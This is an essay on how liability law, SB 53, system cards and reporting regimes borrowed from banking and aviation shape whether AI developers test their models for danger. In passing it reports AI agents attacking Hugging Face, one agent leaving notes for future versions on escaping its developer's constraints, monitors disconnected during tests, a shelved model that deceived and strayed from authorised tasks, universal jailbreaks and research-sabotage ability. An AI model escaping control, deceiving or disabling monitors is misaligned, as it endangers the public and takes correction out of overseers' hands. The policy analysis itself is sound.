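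Two years earlier, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) had advised developers to take substantial precautions, partly because a court would then be less likely to find them negligent. This is compatible with Ramakrishnan's later argument, because a developer that finds a danger has a good defence if it fixes the problem, but has documented its own fault if it releases the model anyway.

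OpenAI has cited its testing as a defence in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. In its answer, filed in November 2025 and quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI said it had done "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before releasing GPT-4o. It said the model had passed and pointed to its published safety scorecard.

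The family's complaint alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) makes similar allegations and quotes a public warning by OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It uses Altman's reply to argue that the company knew its product was dangerous.

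If these allegations are true, the published score will be a weak defence, because a jury may give little weight to a pass in a rushed test. The claim that Altman overruled his staff also shows how a record can expose an individual. An executive who receives a written request for more testing must either grant it or leave evidence of refusing.

State attorneys general have used OpenAI's test history in the same way. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several wrote to the company listing "red flags" from before the attack. According to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. The letter also quotes a report that OpenAI's evaluations produce so much data that employees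 sometimes struggle to keep up. A developer may therefore hold unread evidence of a danger, as Roche did with its 80,000 unassessed reports.

### Records that the law requires

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that companies have an incentive to suppress records of danger, but argue that the law can reverse that incentive. They quote a warning from the legal website FindLaw that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. Where records are voluntary, keeping none is often the safest legal choice for a company.

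If the law requires developers to write risk assessments and lets regulators and courts inspect them, failing to write one is a violation, and a careless one is evidence against the developer. Casper and colleagues expect developers to manage risks better under such a law, since they can no longer avoid creating a record. They also suggest letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, which would make it harder to present a brief test as normal practice. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had such a rule.

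Their argument depends on both parts of the rule, because a developer can fill its records with generalities if nobody inspects them. SB 53 does not provide for routine inspection of the full results. OpenAI, for instance, calls part of one system card a "public summary" of a longer internal report, which it withheld partly because the details could help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but a regulator could read the full report without publishing it.

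### OpenAI's system cards before and after SB 53

OpenAI released two similar coding models, one before and one after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It published the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) in February. The company's framework rates models on several kinds of dangerous capability, and a "High" rating triggers extra safeguards.

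| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | "does not reach High" | Treated as High, because OpenAI "cannot rule out" that it is |
| AI self-improvement | Does not reach High | OpenAI "can rule out" High |
| Biology and chemistry | Treated as High on biology | Treated as High |
| Simulated network attacks completed at least once in 16 tries | 60% of scenarios | 80% of scenarios |

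OpenAI's conclusion on cybersecurity became more guarded after SB 53, but the test results also changed. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The conclusion on self-improvement remained firm. OpenAI would probably have softened that conclusion too if lawyers had told it to hedge everything once false statements carried a penalty.

The February card also contains a good deal of bad news. Testers OpenAI asked to attack one of its safety filters found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get a system to answer forbidden requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another after about 10 hours of work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than any it had tested before. OpenAI also admitted that it reviews the actions of models used inside the company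 only afterwards, so its monitoring cannot reliably prevent harm.

The card also has gaps. It lists four tests of biological and chemical capability, and in all four the model answers questions, mostly about problems with laboratory procedures. None measures whether an amateur can grow a virus with the model's help. OpenAI had already decided to apply the High safeguards, so such a test would not have changed that decision. But the framework has a higher level, called Critical, and treating a model as High does not show how close it is to Critical.

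### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers were using this kind of wording before SB 53. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, aimed mainly at people seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, as it had for earlier models, but it had not concluded that the model was that dangerous. In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Two months later OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risk when it released ChatGPT agent.

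The phrase "we cannot rule out" is legally useful because, much like an opinion in a share prospectus, it is very hard to prove false. OpenAI also wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, which would help it deny knowing that the model was dangerous.

But a company that only wanted to avoid trouble could more easily have said that the model fell below the threshold and released it without the extra safeguards. OpenAI instead introduced monitoring that can send risky requests to a weaker model, and required some users to verify their identity. The rating may also have had some publicity value, since it suggests a very capable model. Altman announced it himself on X, according to Fortune (2026).

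The wording "cannot rule out" also seems accurate, given the mixed evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's three cybersecurity tests suggested that the model was dangerous, but OpenAI explained that a model could pass all three without being able to carry out a serious attack, because the tests lacked active defenders and the clutter of a real network. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran another set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

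The phrase would be more suspicious if a developer used it for years without trying to settle the question, or used it without publishing the scores. It also matters how a developer responds to the uncertainty. OpenAI treated missing proof as a reason to add safeguards for cybersecurity, but as a reason not to add them for another capability in the same card.

### The dispute over long-range autonomy

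That other capability is long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's defence against the Midas Project's complaint depended on its statement that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need the disputed safeguards.

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of computer tasks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a spokesperson also cited the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

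OpenAI disclosed its reading of the framework when it released the model, so it is hard to argue that the company was hiding anything. But it said it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and it clarified the rule just as a model was about to trigger it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan.

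Fortune (2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face revived the question of whether OpenAI had properly introduced these safeguards. The attack involved experimental models, so it does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But it shows why a missing test for autonomy matters. If a safeguard applies only to models with a capability that nobody can measure well, the developer has a reason to delay measuring that capability.

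### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Other developers have also interpreted their own rules generously. Gallagher describes several examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so a critic chose these examples.

In August 2025, before SB 53, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models. It published the score, so it seems to have avoided the consequences of the test by narrowing the rule rather than hiding the result. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

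In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on one difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the base model. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If Google's second answer is right, it ran the tests but users could not see the results.

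Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the clearest sign of the law's influence. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments, including a promise to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy.

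Anthropic wrote the separate framework specifically for SB 53, so the law is very likely a reason for the framework's cautious wording. The dropped commitment has another explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found those capabilities, its own rules could have forced it to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but the incentive is the same as in the worked example, except that the company risked a slowdown under its own policy instead of a fine.

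### A shelved model and three dismissals

OpenAI has also acted on bad results. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

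OpenAI ran these tests, let a bad result delay a product, and said so publicly, although the announcement could help a future plaintiff prove what OpenAI knew. Ramakrishnan's argument implies that a purely self-interested developer would do the opposite. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and another escape would have been far more damaging than a delay. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that is slow or hard to trace.

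On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety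 before its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff share, since details of its models or security could help competitors and hackers. But an evaluator depends on what employees are willing to tell it, and the researchers fear that the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. SB 53's protection for employees might not cover what they tell METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor a manager at OpenAI.

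### What outsiders can and cannot see

SB 53 had been in force for only 11 months by December 2026, and competitors, customers' reactions, injury lawsuits and staff leaks probably influenced developers much more than the law's small fines did. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which created a separate risk of investor lawsuits.

Some of these motives encourage testing. According to Fortune, OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 could help it show regulators and investors that it supports safe AI. A developer with that aim has a reason to run tests and publish the results, whatever the law requires.

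The record also contains little evidence about personal liability, because no officer has to sign a system card under threat of a personal penalty. OpenAI wrote that its leadership and an internal safety group had reviewed the cybersecurity results of earlier models. If a future law punished officers only for what they knew, some companies might stop sending them such results.

It is especially hard for outsiders to see how developers test models used inside the company. SB 53 does not specify what developers must include in their confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers disclose how long such models work without human direction, how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested the models' ability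 to fool their monitors. They accept that some answers would worry regulators, and a developer might not volunteer those answers for that reason.

Outsiders with direct access can find out more. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. He needed Anthropic's permission to do this, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

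Comparing system cards can reveal a test that one developer reports and another leaves out, but not a test that no developer has run. The only record of the idea might be an engineer's email asking for the test, and a company that discourages such emails would lack even that record.

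## Rules that make not knowing costly or reporting safe

The most direct way to stop a developer from avoiding a test is to require it, as the FDA does for new drugs. But a developer can satisfy the requirement with a weak test, and a legislature has to know in advance which tests matter. Some proposals therefore penalise developers for not looking for dangers and leave them to work out what those dangers are. Others make it safer for developers to report what they find.

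### Penalties for not looking

Ramakrishnan sets out four changes that legislatures could make to the law on compensation for injuries:

| What the developer failed to do | When the rule applies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discover and disclose the harm, or take reasonable measures to do so | A victim has successfully sued | The developer, on top of compensation |
| Hire competent, independent outsiders to look for such risks periodically | A victim has successfully sued | The developer, on top of compensation |
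| Hire such outsiders | The developer has wrongfully caused a catastrophe | Its officers and directors, personally |
| Use a safety precaution that a comparable developer used | The developer has wrongfully caused a catastrophe that the precaution might have prevented | The developer, and its officers and directors personally |

Under the third rule, the officer deciding about the virus test could not defend herself by showing that she never knew the model was dangerous. She could protect herself by hiring outsiders to check regularly for such dangers, and she would keep that protection whatever they found. A bad result would therefore threaten her much less, although victims could still use it against the company.

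All four rules apply only after the developer has harmed someone, so their penalties have to be far larger than a fine for a missing test, as in the worked example. An officer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs billions, and insurance may cover what she could pay. The fourth rule also has no effect if every developer skips the virus test, so developers share a reason not to be the first to run it.

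Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such changes would be enough, because any exposure to lawsuits gives a developer some reason not to gather evidence of harm. He also worries that a developer that has caused enormous harm but has not yet lost in court might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, and must empower independent experts or officials to check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he had argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are appearing.

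### Senior managers in British banks

Britain already penalises senior bankers for failing to look for problems, even if no catastrophe follows. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of his or her areas of responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can fine the manager, but must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they took such steps, much like the diligence defence for people who sign a prospectus, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

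The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, shows what reasonable steps can involve. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. In 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB had checked those assurances adequately. The fine did not depend on his knowing that the supplier was unready. An AI officer who accepted her team's word that a model was safe, without asking what they had tested, would be in a similar position under such a rule.

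The fine was small compared with the £48.65 million that TSB paid, and British regulators have rarely fined senior managers for failures of this kind. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and a survey cannot show whether managers found problems they would otherwise have missed. The rule also gives managers a reason to keep records showing that they asked questions. That is better than keeping no records, but managers can collect reassuring paperwork without learning much.

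Ramakrishnan compares his proposal for officers with one for American banking in *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (2026), by Kyle Logue, Robert Thomas and Jeffery Zhang. A negligence standard would cover careless bankers as well as dishonest ones, so ignorance would protect them only if it was reasonable. The standard would also leave courts or regulators to decide, after a failure, how much checking would have been enough.

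### Protected reporting in Danish aviation

Managers who ask for bad news need staff who are willing to report it. In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were often unwilling to report that two aircraft had come too close because they feared sanctions, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Publicity had also discouraged reports. In 1997, freedom of information law required the Danish aviation authority to disclose the contents of safety reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by Christensen (2007), an official at the authority.

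Under rules that came into force in August 2001, pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports had to report safety problems or face a fine. In return, nobody could prosecute or discipline them on the basis of what they reported, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Controllers had to report within 72 hours. Revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. An employer could still retrain a controller or take her off duty if a report showed that she was no longer competent, but not as a punishment.

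The rules also made silence risky. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller was protected only if she reported it too.

Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the reform and 980 in the year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. Reports of aircraft coming too close rose less sharply, from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports were about other events, many of them probably minor. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002 and about 3,700 a year on average up to early 2007.

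Because Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality together, these figures cannot show how much each contributed. The fall after 1997 suggests that confidentiality matters by itself, and a Dutch case suggests that immunity does too. In 1998 an airliner abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, yet controllers' reports fell by half, according to the journalist Moxon. A regulator may therefore lose reports even when penalties are mild or never imposed.

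### The American system and its limits

The American system began in 1976. Two years earlier, a TWA airliner had flown into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ground some weeks before, but their warning had reached only their own airline's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else. The reports go to NASA rather than to the FAA, which can punish pilots. NASA receives tens of thousands a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*.

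The protection is narrower than many people might assume. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets several conditions:

- She filed the report within 10 days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unfit to fly, as NASA (2021) explains.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

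Pilots lose little by reporting an honest mistake, but reporting does not protect them from punishment for deliberately breaking a rule.

### Whether more reports made flying safer

More reports alone do not show whether flying has become safer or more dangerous, and reports help only if someone acts on them. GAIN Working Group E warns that an operation with few reports is not necessarily safe, and regards a rise in reports as healthy.

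The Danish authority did act on one problem. Reports showed many cases in which aircraft had entered runways without permission or nearly done so. In autumn 2002 the authority began a safety campaign, and analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives the number of recorded runway incursions in Danish private aviation:

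| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The rise in 2003 may mean the campaign made pilots more willing to report. The later fall looks like a real improvement, since pilots and others were still filing thousands of reports a year. But private pilots could have grown tired of reporting this particular problem, and the authority had no independent count to check the reports against. Accidents are too rare in a country as small as Denmark to show whether the reform prevented any. Christensen acknowledged that reports can be biased, and that an authority may respond to them with the same solutions it has always used.

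Denmark's air traffic service set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, and looked most closely at the serious cases. This avoided some of the trouble that over-reporting causes in drug trials. A regulator that invited reports without hiring people to read them could have the same trouble with over-reporting as the FDA's cancer office.

### Protecting reports about AI

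*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 experts discussed a similar approach for AI. Participants asked what would happen to a developer, evaluator or government body that revealed how a model could cause harm before anyone had a remedy. They suggested a safe harbour, since people who risk lawsuits or reputational damage have strong reasons to keep quiet. They also wanted a trusted third party outside government and industry to handle the information, and cited NASA's role in aviation. This body could share general lessons widely but give sensitive details only to technical experts, since those details could help attackers.

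Workshop participants did not settle what the safe harbour should cover. The aviation rules are hard to copy because they protect individuals who make unintended mistakes, whereas a company that releases a model after a test shows it is dangerous has made a deliberate choice. If reporting the danger gave the company immunity, it could report, release the model anyway and owe its victims nothing.

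A narrower safe harbour could stop victims from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove the danger in other ways. Like New York's option for firms to acknowledge gaps in their security, this would make it less risky to report a problem honestly. It would do most to reduce hedging and concealment. However, developers might list every conceivable danger so that they could claim protection for whichever one occurred.

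A safe harbour for reports also does little about missing tests. When a Danish air traffic controller makes a mistake, a pilot sees it and may report it, but if a developer never runs the virus test, there may be no one else who knows.

### Exchanging certification for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. Developers could choose to join a body, which would certify those that met its standards and audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for compensation by people harmed when someone else misused its model.

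The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when the model escapes from a test environment. Ball argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network, whose providers are not generally liable when customers use the service to commit crimes. He also thinks competing private bodies would adapt faster than a single regulator.

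This exchange could encourage testing, because a developer would have to let an auditor examine its work to keep its protection. If it failed, victims would bear much of the loss, because someone injured by a misused model would get nothing from a certified developer that had been merely careless. The public would also learn less, because there would be fewer lawsuits like those that helped expose GM's faulty switch and Meta's internal research. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. They could also replace it with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove.

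The exception for recklessness could restore some of the incentive not to test. A developer that released a model after seeing a bad result on a virus test would risk losing its protection, while one that had never run the test might keep it. The certifying body could prevent this by requiring the test, but developers would choose which body to join and might prefer one that didn't require it.

Ball would address that problem with collective punishment. If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax bodies. But the commission might hesitate to impose a penalty that also harms developers who did nothing wrong, especially if only a few companies lead the industry. A smaller penalty that it was willing to use might deter laxity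 better.

### Choosing and paying independent evaluators

Ramakrishnan and Ball both rely on outsiders to check developers' work. Evaluators currently need a developer's permission to test its models in most cases, which, Ramakrishnan points out, gives them a strong reason not to upset the company. Many evaluators also used to work for leading AI companies, and he supposes that many still have friends there or own shares in them.

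Participants in the workshop suggested drawing evaluators from a pool, and Jackson and colleagues list random assignment as one way to reduce conflicts of interest. A developer could not then drop an evaluator that found problems. Participants also thought an organisation that sells services to a developer should not audit that developer. Such rules reduce an already small supply of experts. Ball expects some expertise will have to come from the industry, so he suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off boards and limiting the proportion of staff they make up.

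Payment creates a similar problem. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to report bad results, even if its contract calls it independent. A regulator could instead charge all large developers a levy and pay the evaluators itself. That would make evaluators less financially dependent on developers, but they would then depend on the regulator's budget and the politicians who set it.

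Evaluators also need enough access to do more than repeat the developer's own tests. To find out whether a model can coach an amateur through growing a virus, they may need weeks with a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. If they have only the public version, they might report that they found no danger when the model had just refused to answer. To check models a developer uses internally, they need logs and conversations with staff.

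An evaluation's result is of limited use if only the developer sees it, as New York's unpublished hiring audits show. A compromise is to send the full report to a regulator and a summary to the public. This rule could discourage developers from commissioning voluntary evaluations, so it works best when evaluation is compulsory.

Evaluators may also fear lawsuits over dangers they missed. Ramakrishnan suggests that the law might hold some of them liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and might exempt non-profit safety testers entirely. That would make evaluators easier to recruit, but victims would have less recourse if an evaluator did poor work.

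### Whether strict liability removes the reward for ignorance

Strict liability applies however careful a developer was, so the developer gains nothing by arguing that it could not reasonably have known of a danger. In principle, it should therefore want to find dangers early and fix them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would apply this rule to frontier developers. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or within a year. Developers that let people download a model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. They could not use contracts to shift the cost to customers. The institute argues that victims cannot prove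 carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, supports strict liability for a different reason. He expects courts in negligence cases to ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model. Similarly, a court judging a road accident asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Strict liability would make developers consider every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Developers would pay for the harm that occurred, so nobody would have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is.

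Weil helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island. In one of his examples, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals people's identities to do so. If neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft, the original developer would pay.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about negligence. He argues that courts can treat releasing a dangerous model as careless in itself, even if nobody knew how to make it safer. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

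His main reply is that victims must still prove causation under strict liability. Since they no longer have to prove carelessness, causation becomes the main issue left to dispute, and evidence that the model can do the kind of harm at issue becomes more damaging to the developer. Punitive damages for disregarding a known danger would also remain possible, so developers would still have reasons to stay ignorant even though strict liability removes one.

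Ramakrishnan's other objection is that a developer cannot pay more than it owns. He gives an example in which a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and the developer has $5 billion. The table adds the cost of each safety programme to the average loss from a catastrophe:

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
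|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but the developer would choose the basic one. A negligence rule could improve on this if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer could then pay $50 million and escape liability, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. Contrary to Ramakrishnan's view, negligence would not also encourage the comprehensive programme on these figures, because $200 million is more than the developer expects to lose by staying with the basic one.

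A richer developer under strict liability would choose the comprehensive programme. With $100 billion to lose, a little more than Anthropic raised in its share offering, it would expect to pay $1.01 billion with the basic programme, $550 million with the advanced one and $300 million with the comprehensive one. A negligence rule would require only what the court considered reasonable. The argument from insolvency is therefore strongest for small developers and the largest catastrophes, and much weaker for harms near the model bill's $1 billion threshold, which a large developer could pay for.

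Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for some extreme behaviour, such as a chatbot confirming a user's obvious delusions. He also proposes a middle course within negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging someone to commit suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer would then gain less from having no test records, and might need them to show that it took care. The rule would probably help less when a person deliberately misuses a model, because the model may have worked as its user intended.
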